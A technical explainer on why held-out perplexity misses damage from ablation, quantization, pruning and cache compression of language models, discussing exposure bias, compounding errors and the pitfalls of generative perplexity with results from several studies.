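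In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the direction from every token except the first raised perplexity by only 0.3%, compared with 86% when the first token was included. But it left fewer standalone answers unchanged, 60% instead of 72%. The version with lower perplexity therefore changed more answers.

Armstrong suggests that g carries part of the model's general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as the memory of its previous answer. This is plausible because g is computed by subtracting activations after No from activations after Yes. A change in that tendency barely affects perplexity on WikiText, since Wikipedia articles rarely contain one-word replies to questions. MMLU doesn't measure it either, because its answers are letters.

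As with an edited fact, the scored text doesn't include the context where the model's behavior changed. But an edit to a fact about Sri Lanka matters only when someone asks about Sri Lanka, whereas yes/no questions are common. The standalone test revealed the problem because it used the kind of prompt that the ablation was most likely to disturb.

### Less creative stories at the same perplexity

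Ablation can also target a component, such as one attention head, instead of a direction. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over a reference text. They measured the creativity of short stories written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and selected the ten components in each model whose ablation lowered it most.

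They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 with a window of 2,048 tokens and a stride of 512:

| Model | Original perplexity | Average perplexity after ablation | Log-perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.501 | 6.512 | 0.0017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.395 | 6.414 | 0.0030 |

Both changes are about a tenth of the increase from storing Llama 3 8B in 4 bits, or less.

This is good evidence against broad damage. The ablation acts on every token, including the first one in each window, so a badly broken sink would probably have raised the loss almost everywhere. The check can detect such damage. When Glazer and colleagues ablated a whole MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), perplexity got much worse, so they divided each block into quarters and ablated those instead.

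The check is much weaker evidence that the models still write stories as well as before. WikiText contains encyclopaedia articles, and even there a small average change could hide larger losses on a few tokens. The published figures are also averages over ablated components, so ablating one component could have done more harm than ablating the others. Scoring human-written stories before and after the ablation would have tested more directly whether the models got worse at predicting fiction.

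Glazer and colleagues had each model score the other's stories, but they tested only whether ablation raised perplexity. Ablation could also do damage that lowers perplexity, because bland or repetitive stories are easy to predict. One of their two creativity measures is the average difference in meaning between neighbouring sentences, which would also fall if a model began repeating itself. A model could therefore lose creativity through repetition and still pass both perplexity checks.

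The drop in creativity also calls for some caution. Llama has more than 1,100 candidate components, so some would rank among the ten with the largest measured drops by chance even if no component had a special role in creativity. Glazer and colleagues reduced this risk by combining the rankings from two story benchmarks, but they don't report how large the drops were.

The tests of factual knowledge are better evidence against general damage. Ablating several of the selected components made the models more accurate on two sets of trivia and search questions, and the gains were larger than those from ablating almost any of 200 randomly chosen components. The answers stayed about the same length. A model that had simply become worse at language would be unlikely to get more of these questions right.

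## Low-bit models that fail on their own text

Held-out perplexity averages a model's errors over prefixes that people wrote (teacher forcing), so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. When the model generates text for users, it continues from prefixes it wrote itself, and one mistake can lead to more. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Any model trained on fixed text has some exposure bias, and an intervention can increase it. Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes some of its answers. Below 3 bits, a model may still pick the right answer from a list but be unable to finish a page of mathematics.

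### A rare loop and a long answer

Suppose a modified model behaves like the original, except that at each token it has a 0.1% chance of starting to repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit.

This fault raises perplexity on held-out text by only 0.1%, because the token that starts the loop, like the garbage token in the earlier example, never appears in that text. Storing Llama 3 8B at about 6 bits per weight raises perplexity more than three times as much. KL(p‖q) on the same held-out text is only 0.001 nats per token for this fault.

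When the model writes an answer of T tokens, the chance that it reaches the end without looping is 0.999^T:

| Length of answer (tokens) | Rise in perplexity | Answers that derail | Average number of tokens lost to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.1% | 12% | 8 |
| 410 | 0.1% | 34% | 74 |
| 3,200 | 0.1% | 96% | 2,242 |

When these low-bit models generate text, one bad token spoils everything after it instead of remaining an isolated error. The damage therefore depends on the length of the answer, and perplexity doesn't measure this effect.

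### From errors per token to errors per answer

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analyse the problem with tools from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. The learner trains only on situations the expert got into, so it may not learn what to do after a mistake the expert would never make. For a language model, the expert (or oracle) is the true distribution of text, and a situation is a prefix.

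Let ε be the model's average divergence from the oracle per token, measured after true prefixes. This is the KL(D‖q) from the identity for log-perplexity, so ε equals log-perplexity minus the entropy of the text. The regret is the total of the same divergence over T tokens, measured after prefixes that the model wrote. Arora and colleagues give these bounds:

Tε ≤ regret ≤ T²ε

The lower bound assumes that errors don't accumulate, so the model does as well after its own prefixes as after true ones. The upper bound assumes the worst case, in which one error ruins every later token. The first error can occur at any of T positions, with a chance of about ε at each, and it ruins at most T tokens. In the looping example, where ε is the chance of a slip, a 130-token answer should lose between 0.13 and 16.9 tokens. It loses 8 on average, about half of the worst case.

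The upper bound also assumes that the loss on each token is at least as large as the error it stands for, which is either 0 or 1. In the original imitation-learning result, a ruined token adds at most 1 to the regret. KL divergence has no maximum, so a regret measured in KL could exceed T²ε. The lower bound can fail too, because a model might write simple text that it predicts better than human text. Even where both bounds hold, they differ by a factor of T, so for 3,200 tokens, a known perplexity leaves the regret uncertain by a factor of 3,200.

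To measure regret, Arora and colleagues used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 as a substitute for the oracle, and compared it with the smallest ordinary GPT-2. The ordinary model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512 tokens. Its log-perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token, but at only 0.40 with regret divided by length.

The first correlation is nearly guaranteed because the two quantities differ by a constant. The second appears to compare different text lengths for a single unmodified model, so it can't show how well perplexity ranks modified models.

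Their comparison of decoding methods is better evidence. Perplexity doesn't depend on how a program chooses tokens from the model's probabilities, so it is the same in all of the model's rows below. The excess error is the percentage by which regret exceeds the lower bound.

| How the program chose tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
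| Beam search (keeps the five best candidates) | 70% | 81% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling with more randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

With greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued a passage about a naval blockade by repeating the same sentence. More randomness reduced the repetition, perhaps because an unlikely token can break a loop early.

Errors accumulated far more slowly than in the worst case, although Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic. An excess of 70% means that the regret was 1.7 times its lower bound, while the upper bound at this length is about 500 times the lower bound. The measurement may understate the damage because the oracle is also a GPT-2 model and may itself assign high probability to further repetitions of a sentence.

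### Qwen3 below three bits

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, looked for exposure bias in heavily quantized models. They rounded the weights of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits, using 16 levels for some weights and three for the rest. After plain rounding, the models scored zero on all five benchmarks that required writing.

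Chen and colleagues used quantization-aware distillation to repair the low-bit models. The quantized model (the student) is trained to match the probabilities of its full-precision original (the teacher) on a fixed collection of texts. The training minimises KL(p‖q) after prefixes from these texts, never after prefixes the student generated, so it has the same limitation as perplexity.

They then compared each repaired model's scores with those of the original model. The table shows averages over the three models and two precisions. The question-answering score covers nine multiple-choice benchmarks. A program scores these by comparing the likelihoods the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model doesn't generate any text.

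| Test | Typical length of the original's answer (tokens) | Share of original score retained |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Nothing to write | 86% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 130 | 56% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 130 | 59% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 410 | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 3,200 | 16% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models lose more when they have to write more, but part of the first gap comes from guessing. The models ruined by plain rounding still scored about 35% on question answering, where the originals scored 46% to 62%. If we subtract the ruined models' scores from those of the repaired and original models, the repaired models retained about 60% of the originals' advantage. That is almost the same as on GSM8K and MBPP, so having to write a short answer seems to have caused little extra loss. The drop to 27% on MATH-500 remains after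 this subtraction.

The benchmarks that need longer answers are also harder. The original Qwen3-1.7B scored 69% on GSM8K, 54% on MATH-500 and 32% on AMC23. A damaged model might stop solving the hardest problems first even if it could answer them in one word, so the falling percentages don't show whether the cause is length or difficulty.

The measured figures also don't fit a constant risk of derailment. A model that retains 57% at 130 tokens would have a risk of about 0.43% per token. At that rate, it would retain 17% at 410 tokens and almost nothing at 3,200, but the measured figures are 27% and 16%. The 16% is unreliable, because AMC23 has 40 problems and the original 0.6B model solved only 8% of them. Some answers are probably much more fragile than others, and some models may recover from their mistakes.

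The outputs are more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues ran the 0.6B model at 2.79 bits on 200 MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding. After the teacher-forced repair, 95% of its outputs used up the token budget without finishing, compared with 27% for the original, and 70% ended in a repeated eight-token sequence, compared with 12%. On the shorter GSM8K problems, 32% used up the budget and 30% ended in repetition, compared with 5% and 2% for the original. The original and repaired models finished at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens, and then their rates diverged. A model that only lacked mathematical knowledge would be more likely to finish with a wrong answer.

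The experiment is evidence that a model can recover on one teacher-forced test and still fail when it generates its own text. It doesn't show that WikiText perplexity would have missed the damage, because the teacher-forced test measured the likelihood of answer options instead. Perplexity rose sharply for Llama 3 8B at about 2 bits, and it probably rose noticeably for these Qwen3 models too, even after the repair.

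The same caution about guessing applies to other quantization methods in the study. At about 2 bits, four of them left Qwen3-1.7B unable to solve any of the programming problems, while it retained 67–80% of its question-answering score. The version ruined by plain rounding retained 65%, so the weakest of the four had preserved almost none of the model's question-answering ability. Chen and colleagues take these scores as a sign that a model can keep its knowledge after losing the ability to write out a solution. The strongest method at 2.79 bits is a better example of this, since it retained 93% on question answering and 89% on MBPP, but 58% on MATH-500.

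### Training on the model's own prefixes

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar prefixes, training on those prefixes should help. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second stage, called on-policy distillation:

1. The quantized student writes several answers to each problem.
2. The full-precision teacher reads each answer and gives its own probabilities for every token, after the prefix that the student wrote.
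3. A program checks whether the final answer is correct or, for programming problems, whether the code passes its tests.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and makes correct answers more likely than the student's other attempts.

For the 0.6B model at 2.79 bits, this cut repetition on MATH-500 from 70% to 17%. The share of outputs that used up the budget fell from 95% to 53%, still about twice the original model's 27%. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. Across four models (the three Qwen3 models and Falcon3-1B) and both precisions, the average share of the original MATH-500 score that the low-bit models reached rose from 35% to 70%.

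Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues continued the teacher-forced training on the same problems for the same number of steps, using teacher-written answers. On-policy training did better in all 16 comparisons. For example, with Qwen3-1.7B at 2.79 bits, it reached 45.6% on MATH-500, compared with 23.2% for the control. Doubling or tripling the mathematics stage of the teacher-forced training didn't close the gap on GSM8K.

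But the two kinds of training differ in more than the source of their prefixes. The on-policy stage rewarded correct answers, and the control didn't. The on-policy stage also replaced KL(p‖q) with KL(q‖p), which penalizes q more heavily for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under p, such as one that starts a loop. That change might reduce repetition by itself.

The 0.6B model was also trained with a stronger teacher, the 1.7B model. With its own original as the teacher, it gained 2.8 points on GSM8K instead of 13.9. After the full procedure, it scored 43.1% on GSM8K, higher than the 41.6% it had before quantization, so the training must have taught it something new as well as repairing the damage. The larger students learned from their own originals, and a bigger teacher brought them no consistent benefit.

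The reward term contributed very little to the total training loss, but that doesn't show how much it affected training. The method compares each answer with the student's other answers to the same problem, so rewards above and below average largely cancel in the total.

### A repair without rewards

O'Neill and Reid (2026), in *Looped Latent Attention*, ran an experiment without two of these complications. They compressed the cache of activations that Ouro-1.4B keeps from earlier tokens. The model passes each token through the same stack of layers four times, so it stores four sets of activations for each token. A small added component, the codec, compresses the four sets into one shorter record and reconstructs them when needed. The model's own weights stay the same.

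O'Neill and Reid first trained the codec to keep KL(p‖q) low on text supplied to the model. They then trained it further on text the compressed model had written, using the same direction of KL and no rewards or filtering for correct answers. The table shows results on MATH-500, where the uncompressed model scored 74% and gave no final answer on 2% of problems.

| Cache compression | Accuracy before training on its own text | Accuracy after | No final answer, before | No final answer, after |
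|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | 46% | 70% | 21% | 6% |
| 4 times | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| 5.33 times | 53% | 69% | 12% | 3% |
| 10.67 times | 65% | 69% | 9% | 7% |
| 21.33 times | 66% | 62% | 11% | 5% |

This is stronger evidence that the prefixes themselves matter, because neither a reward nor a change in the direction of KL can explain the improvement. But the second stage involved extra training, and O'Neill and Reid don't report a version trained for the same time on teacher-forced text.

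Before the second stage, 21-fold compression of the cache reduced accuracy less than fourfold compression did, although O'Neill and Reid report a higher KL from the uncompressed model for the smaller cache (0.128 nats, compared with 0.059). If those figures belong to the same codecs, KL on supplied text ranked the two in the wrong order for long solutions. The codecs may come from different training runs, so this is only tentative.

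At the highest compression, the second stage made the model finish its answers more often but no more accurately. O'Neill and Reid infer that the smallest cache had lost information that no training could restore. Distinguishing finished answers from correct ones is useful for quantized models too.

They also sorted the answers by length at 3.2 times compression. As answers got longer, accuracy fell a little for the uncompressed model, which they attribute to harder problems, and much faster for the compressed one. This comparison only partly controls for difficulty, because they sorted by the length of each model's own answers, and a model stuck in a loop writes a long answer even to an easy problem. Some of the failures therefore landed in the longest group because the model was looping. Sorting by the length of the uncompressed model's answer to the same problem would avoid this.

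### Can a model recover from its own mistakes?

The worst case assumes that a model can't recover from its mistakes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103 and compared its continuations of real text with its continuations of text it had written. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with the length of the text being continued.

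Neither happened. With beginnings of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio of the two scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference text, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. To check the measure, He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real beginnings. The unshuffled versions scored 6% to 10% better, so the test could detect a badly damaged beginning. Still, the model wrote fairly good text after shuffled words, and its output had some grammatical structure even after words drawn at random. He and colleagues call this ability self-recovery.

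Recovery changes the arithmetic of the looping example. Suppose that a model in the loop has a 2% chance of leaving it at each token, so that a loop lasts 50 tokens on average. However long the model writes, the share of its text inside loops never exceeds

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.02) = 4.8%

Total error then grows in proportion to length instead of length squared. The dispute over compounding errors is largely about the chance of recovery, which held-out perplexity doesn't measure.

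Arora et al. present their results as evidence against this conclusion, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. He et al. used plain sampling and short prefixes. Arora et al. found that plain sampling had an excess error of 39% over a much longer text, and that this excess grew roughly in proportion to length. At 60 tokens it would be about 5%, which is easy to miss with a measure like BLEU.

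Neither study used a quantized model, and an error does less harm in encyclopaedia text than in a calculation. A model can return to fluent prose after a strange sentence, and a reader may hardly notice, but fluent prose after a wrong number doesn't fix the calculation unless the model goes back and corrects the number.

### Damage in a single step

Accumulated errors don't explain all of the failure. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed seven layers, a quarter of the total, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked it to solve arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. One test checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable of the ten digits. In the other, the model wrote its answer freely. They repeated both tests after fine-tuning the pruned model on answers written by the original model.

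| Version | Correct digit ranked first | Correct free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |
| Pruned, then fine-tuned | 74% | 59% |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 59 points in the first test and 58 in the second. In the first test, the model makes one prediction from a prefix that it didn't write, so there is nothing to compound. The gap between the two columns stays at 15 or 16 points throughout, which means that free writing made the model less accurate but didn't add to the loss from pruning. (The answers are very short, so this test gives errors little room to build up.)

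A local error can still ruin a long answer. In one example, a pruned model was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It set up the problem correctly, wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 instead of 192, and carried the wrong number into the next step. The text was fluent and the model didn't loop. Perplexity on text with many worked sums could have detected this weakness in arithmetic, but Wikipedia articles contain few of them.

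Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers from three models and found that repetition did not reliably indicate failure. Removing some layers from Qwen and Llama sharply lowered their scores in mathematics and programming, though the text stayed largely coherent. Removing one layer from Mistral made it ramble, but only after it had given a valid answer, so its score hardly changed.

To find out what kinds of mistakes pruning causes, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen model and 100 from the fine-tuned pruned model. Pure arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23, while logic errors barely changed, from 67 to 66. They conclude that calculation accounts for a larger share of the failures after pruning. But the pruned model got 71% of all questions wrong, compared with 11% for the original. As a share of all questions, logic errors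 therefore rose from about 7% to 47% and pure arithmetic errors from about 1.5% to 16%, which means damaged arithmetic explains only part of the loss.

Chen and colleagues describe their quantized model as having lost its trajectory, not its arithmetic. They didn't test arithmetic separately, so a similar weakness in single steps could explain some of the model's MATH-500 losses, but not why so many outputs ended in repetition.

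### How a disturbance spreads during decoding

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, trace how the two kinds of damage combine. When a pruned model predicts its next token, its output can differ from the original's for three reasons:

- The missing weights change how it processes the current token.
- The missing weights also changed the activations it stored while reading the prompt. This disturbance stays fixed while the model writes.
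- The model may already have written different tokens. This disturbance can grow, because each altered token affects the ones after it.

Teacher forcing includes the first two effects but not the third. The pruned model processes the true prefix with its own damaged weights, so errors in its stored activations affect the score.

The study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that lacked eight attention layers. The two models made similar predictions at the first step, when both had read the same prompt, but their predictions diverged sharply within a few steps. Accumulating errors could explain this, but different wording would produce much the same pattern. Once one model has written "She sold" and the other "In May", their next-word probabilities should differ even if both will reach the right answer. A fair test of damage would compare the models' predictions after the same prefix.

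The study also suggests that multiple-choice scores can hold steady because the letters A, B, C and D are often far from the model's most probable tokens, so their relative order can stay the same while the top of the ranking changes. Removing eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct left its average on five multiple-choice benchmarks almost unchanged, at 69.8% compared with 69.3%, but its average on five writing tasks fell from 22.3% to 13.2%. Removing eight MLP blocks instead left the multiple-choice average at 64.3% and the writing average at 0.8%.

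In *Demystifying When Pruning Works*, quantization changed the predictions less than pruning did. With AWQ, KL divergence from the original model stayed low for the early generation steps and then jumped. The paper attributes the jump mainly to extra text the model generated after answering the question, so it isn't clear evidence that the solution went wrong.

### Reading and writing at different precisions

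If compounding were the main problem, low precision should do much more harm while a model writes than while it reads. *Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two phases separately, using a 4-bit format for weights and activations in one and 16 bits in the other. It averaged scores over five benchmarks involving long documents, tool use or long conversations.

| Precision | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-26B |
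|---|---|---|
| 16 bits throughout | 40.4 | 63.8 |
| 4 bits for reading, 16 for writing | 38.3 | 60.2 |
| 16 bits for reading, 4 for writing | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 bits throughout | 33.6 | 53.3 |

Writing at low precision was slightly worse than reading at low precision, by 1.6 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Gemma. These small gaps are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors made while reading are harmless and errors made while writing compound. However, the inputs in such tasks can be tens of times longer than the outputs. Quantized writing therefore affected far fewer tokens but did at least as much damage, so each of those tokens probably mattered more.

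Long mathematical answers give a larger contrast. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 67.8% at 16 bits, 55.3% at 4 bits throughout, and 66.7% when it processed the prompt at 4 bits and generated the answer at 16. The prompts are short, so this largely shows that the model needs the precision while it generates the answer. These scores don't show whether the low-precision model fails because small errors accumulate or because it gets individual steps wrong. On the easier MATH-500, using 4 bits throughout did no harm (94.1%, compared with 93.7% at 16 bits), so long answers don't always fail at 4 bits.

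## Changing whose text is scored

A change in held-out perplexity compares how far the source model p and the modified model q each are from human text, not how far q is from p. A tester can instead score text generated by one of the two models. If p generates it, the expected change in log-perplexity equals KL(p‖q). If q generates it, the score also covers what happens after q makes mistakes, but it needs a correction because a broken model may generate text that is very easy to predict.

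### Text from the source model

*CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used text from the source model to test how well coding agents (language models that write and run programs on their own) can compress other models. Six agents compressed Nemotron-3.5 and Qwen3.5, which have about 120 billion parameters each, and Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion. Each agent compressed each model under a tighter and a looser storage limit, which makes 36 submissions. The agents had eight hours and one graphics card for each task, and could combine quantization, pruning and further training.

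The scoring works as follows:

1. Take 256 passages of 512 tokens from a collection of training documents.
2. Let the uncompressed model continue each passage for 1,536 tokens at temperature one, without truncation. In other words, draw every token from exactly the probabilities that the model gives.
3. Have both models score these 393,216 tokens. The original passages serve only as context and don't count.
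4. Subtract the uncompressed model's log-perplexity from the compressed model's.

Because p wrote the scored tokens, the expected difference is KL(p‖q), averaged over p's own prefixes.

A model's perplexity on its own samples is the exponential of its entropy. These values are low, at 1.69 for Nemotron, 2.76 for Qwen3.5 and 3.22 for Qwen3.8, but they vary with the passages. The unmodified Nemotron scored 1.79 on a second set of 256 passages drawn in the same way. This difference of 0.060 nats is larger than the increase from some of the compressed versions, so the original and compressed models have to score the same tokens.

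The result is still an estimate, and it can even be negative by chance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes a less noisy estimator. It computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of ln(p/q) for the sampled token alone, and averages the results. This lowers the variance without changing the expected value, but storing the full distributions takes more space.

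The choice of text affected at least one agent's decisions. While compressing Qwen3.5, Claude Opus 5.5 at first gave extra precision to the early layers. After it switched its own tests to text that a model had generated, it favoured the later layers, and its official score improved. (The official score also used generated text, so the agreement doesn't show that users would prefer the second design.)

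### Why truncated samples break the equality

Most programs that generate text don't draw from the model's full distribution. They often discard unlikely tokens first, or lower the temperature, which moves probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Call the distribution that the program really uses s. The expected log-perplexity change is then

KL(s‖q) − KL(s‖p)

which is again a difference between two distances, with s in place of human text.

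Suppose p gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and truncation keeps the program from ever drawing the third. The modified model q gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the third token's probability has fallen by more than half. KL(p‖q) is 0.034 nats. But q gives a higher probability than p to both tokens that can appear in the text, so its perplexity on that text is 6% lower than p's, and the damage looks like an improvement.

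Low temperature has a similar effect. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the first one 84% of the time. On that text, an overconfident q with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a perplexity 5% lower than p's, even though KL(p‖q) is 0.028 nats.

Computing the exact KL at each position avoids most of this problem, because it averages over p's real probabilities regardless of which token the program drew. The prefixes would still come from s, so the average across positions would cover more predictable text than p writes at temperature one.

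### Compressed models that failed the answer test

To pass, a compressed model also had to keep at least 80% of the original's accuracy on 150 questions, 50 each from GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and TriviaQA. The agents saw perplexity scores during their search but not the results of this test.

Of the 36 submissions, 29 passed, including all 18 under the looser limits. Under the tighter limits, six failed the answer test and one ran out of time while answering. The lowest-perplexity submission for each model and limit raised perplexity by 3.4% on average, or about 0.033 nats per token. That is close to the KL from storing Llama 3 8B in 4 bits. These six versions answered 77.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 79.6% for the originals.

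Perplexity separated the good submissions from the bad ones fairly well. Every submission whose perplexity rose by less than 18% passed, and every one whose perplexity rose by more than 34% failed. Between those values, perplexity did not reliably predict which submissions passed. The table also includes a simple baseline, in which GPTQ stores nearly all the weights at the same bit width.

| Source model and limit | Compressed by | Log-perplexity change | Correct answers, compressed | Correct answers, original |
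|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5, 32 GiB | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.195 | 88 | 120 |
| Nemotron-3.5, 32 GiB | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.211 | 113 | 120 |
| Qwen3.8, 8 GiB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.285 | 92 | 111 |
| Qwen3.8, 12 GiB | Uniform GPTQ | 0.096 | 69 | 111 |
| Qwen3.8, 12 GiB | GLM 5.3, first run | 0.049 | 121 | 111 |
| Qwen3.8, 12 GiB | GLM 5.3, second run | 0.041 | 103 | 111 |

A score on 150 questions typically varies by about five or six questions by chance. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about eight questions if they are independent, and usually less here, because all versions of a model answered the same questions. Kimi's Nemotron has slightly lower perplexity than MiniMax's but answered 25 fewer questions correctly, a difference of about three standard errors. The GPTQ baseline's log-perplexity changed a third as much as that of DeepSeek's much smaller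 Qwen3.8, but it answered 23 fewer questions correctly. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

The pairs that Zhong and colleagues highlight are weaker evidence. Three successive versions of Qwen3.8 by Claude Sonnet 5.5 had perplexities of 3.257, 3.253 and 3.253, and gave 111, 104 and 115 correct answers. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the largest gap, 11 answers, exceeds two standard errors only when fewer than about 30 answers flipped. In another pair, with perplexities of 2.817 and 2.818, the scores were 120 and 124. If only four answers flipped, they would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. These pairs show that answers change even when perplexity barely changes, but they don't show that one version is better than another.

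The two GLM runs make a stronger case. Zhong and colleagues had the agent repeat the whole task from the beginning, and the second model had lower perplexity but 18 fewer correct answers. That exceeds two standard errors unless more than half of all answers flipped. (They repeated four tasks, and in the other three the score moved by two questions at most.)

### What the source model's text leaves out

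In this test, the compressed model never continues its own text, so errors that compound during generation don't affect the score. Among the rejected submissions, pruned models by GLM and MiniMax wrote HumanEval answers that broke off or repeated themselves. The original models' wrong answers were mostly complete programs that ran but failed the tests.

Optimizing the score can also damage a skill. While compressing Qwen3.8 to 8 GiB, Opus reduced the rise in perplexity from 6.2% to 4.6% over successive versions, partly by training the compressed model to imitate the original. Across the trained versions, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 44 to 36 out of 50, while scores on the other two benchmarks improved. Opus tested mathematics during this training but not on its last versions. The drop is only about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance.

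A high score also doesn't show what caused it. One of MiniMax's versions of Nemotron had a perplexity 11% above the original's, which could have been caused by compression. MiniMax compared the probabilities from two ways of running the same weights, found that they disagreed, and traced the disagreement to a bug that mixed up parts of the model. Fixing the bug cut the increase to 4.5%.

Text from p, like human text, rarely contains the garbage tokens that only q would produce, so a tester has to sample text from q to find them.

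### Text from the modified model

Generative perplexity is the perplexity a reference model assigns to text sampled from the model under test. For checking an intervention, the natural reference is p. If p assigns high perplexity to q's text, q has presumably changed.

For each token that q writes,

−ln p(token | prefix) = −ln q(token | prefix) + ln [q(token | prefix) / p(token | prefix)]

Averaging both sides over q's samples gives

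ln generative perplexity = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the samples per token and both terms are averages over prefixes that q wrote. Unlike the entropy of held-out text, H(q) can change with the intervention, so it doesn't cancel when we subtract one model's score from the other's:

ln generative perplexity of q − ln generative perplexity of p = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

If q loses variety faster than it moves away from p, the right-hand side is negative and the damaged model gets the better score.

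Take the looping model from before, which has a 0.1% chance at each token of starting to repeat a phrase, and let it write answers of 3,200 tokens. Assume that p's ordinary text has a perplexity of 3.22, as Qwen3.8's does, that p gives the token that starts a loop one chance in a million, and that once a loop is running, p gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99. (Language models are good at predicting repetition.) The figures per token are then:

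| | Source model | Looping model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the samples (nats) | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| KL(q‖p) (nats) | 0 | 0.009 |
| Generative perplexity | 3.22 | 1.44 |

The looping model ruins 96% of its answers, yet its generative perplexity is less than half of the source model's.

A tester who can run q can easily remove the entropy term by scoring the samples with both models and subtracting q's average negative log-probability from p's. The difference estimates KL(q‖p), which is zero only if the models assign the same next-token probabilities after every prefix that q can generate. The probabilities used for q must be the ones the samples were drawn from, including the effects of any truncation or temperature. Otherwise the result is again a difference between two divergences.

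Subtraction removes the advantage of repetition but doesn't penalize it much. In the example, KL(q‖p) is only 0.009 nats, because p also gives high probability to a loop continuing once it has begun. A tester still needs to count repetitions directly.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scores each steered answer by its average negative log-probability under the unsteered model, which is the logarithm of generative perplexity. The paper describes this score as a measure of how natural the text appears to that model. For long conversations, it also counts sentences that resemble earlier ones and four-token sequences that recur from one turn to the next. Adding the same vector at every token led to a lot of repetition, while two methods that changed only the tokens on the wrong side of a threshold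 led to much less. Because the score doesn't subtract the steered model's own negative log-probability, a low value could mean either natural or monotonous text, and the repetition counts help distinguish the two.

### Word lists that match trained models

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows how misleading the entropy term can be. It studies diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability such a model gives to a text usually takes too much computation to find, so researchers can't measure the model's held-out perplexity exactly or subtract its entropy. Most report generative perplexity instead, with GPT-2 Large as the reference.

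Franca and Tong built four text generators from counts of common words and phrases, without any training, and compared them with trained models. Each text has 1,024 tokens. The third column gives the entropy of the word counts within each text, which researchers report to check for repetition. MAUVE, in the last column, compares whole collections of texts and is 1 when they match.

| Generator | Generative perplexity | Word entropy within a text | MAUVE |
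|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| An ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM, a trained diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| The 400 most common tokens in order, over and over | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| 512 random tokens, then the same 512 again | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Common five-token phrases in random order | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
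| Random draws from the 64 most common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

A repeated list of 400 tokens scores better than Plaid on generative perplexity and better than real text on word entropy. Its perplexity of 19.6 corresponds to an average of 2.98 nats per token. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 gave each token in the first pass through the list a probability of about one in 2,000 (7.6 nats) and then predicted every repetition perfectly, which would give that average.

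This generator writes the same text every time, so its true entropy is zero and all 2.98 nats are divergence from GPT-2. Word entropy can't show this because it measures variety within a text, not between texts. The safeguard does catch the random draws from 64 tokens, whose word entropy is far below that of real text.

A model gets the lowest possible generative perplexity by always writing the reference model's most probable text. Even perfect samples from the reference model have higher perplexity. If a modified model's generative perplexity is below the source model's, that is therefore a warning of lost variety, not a sign of improvement.

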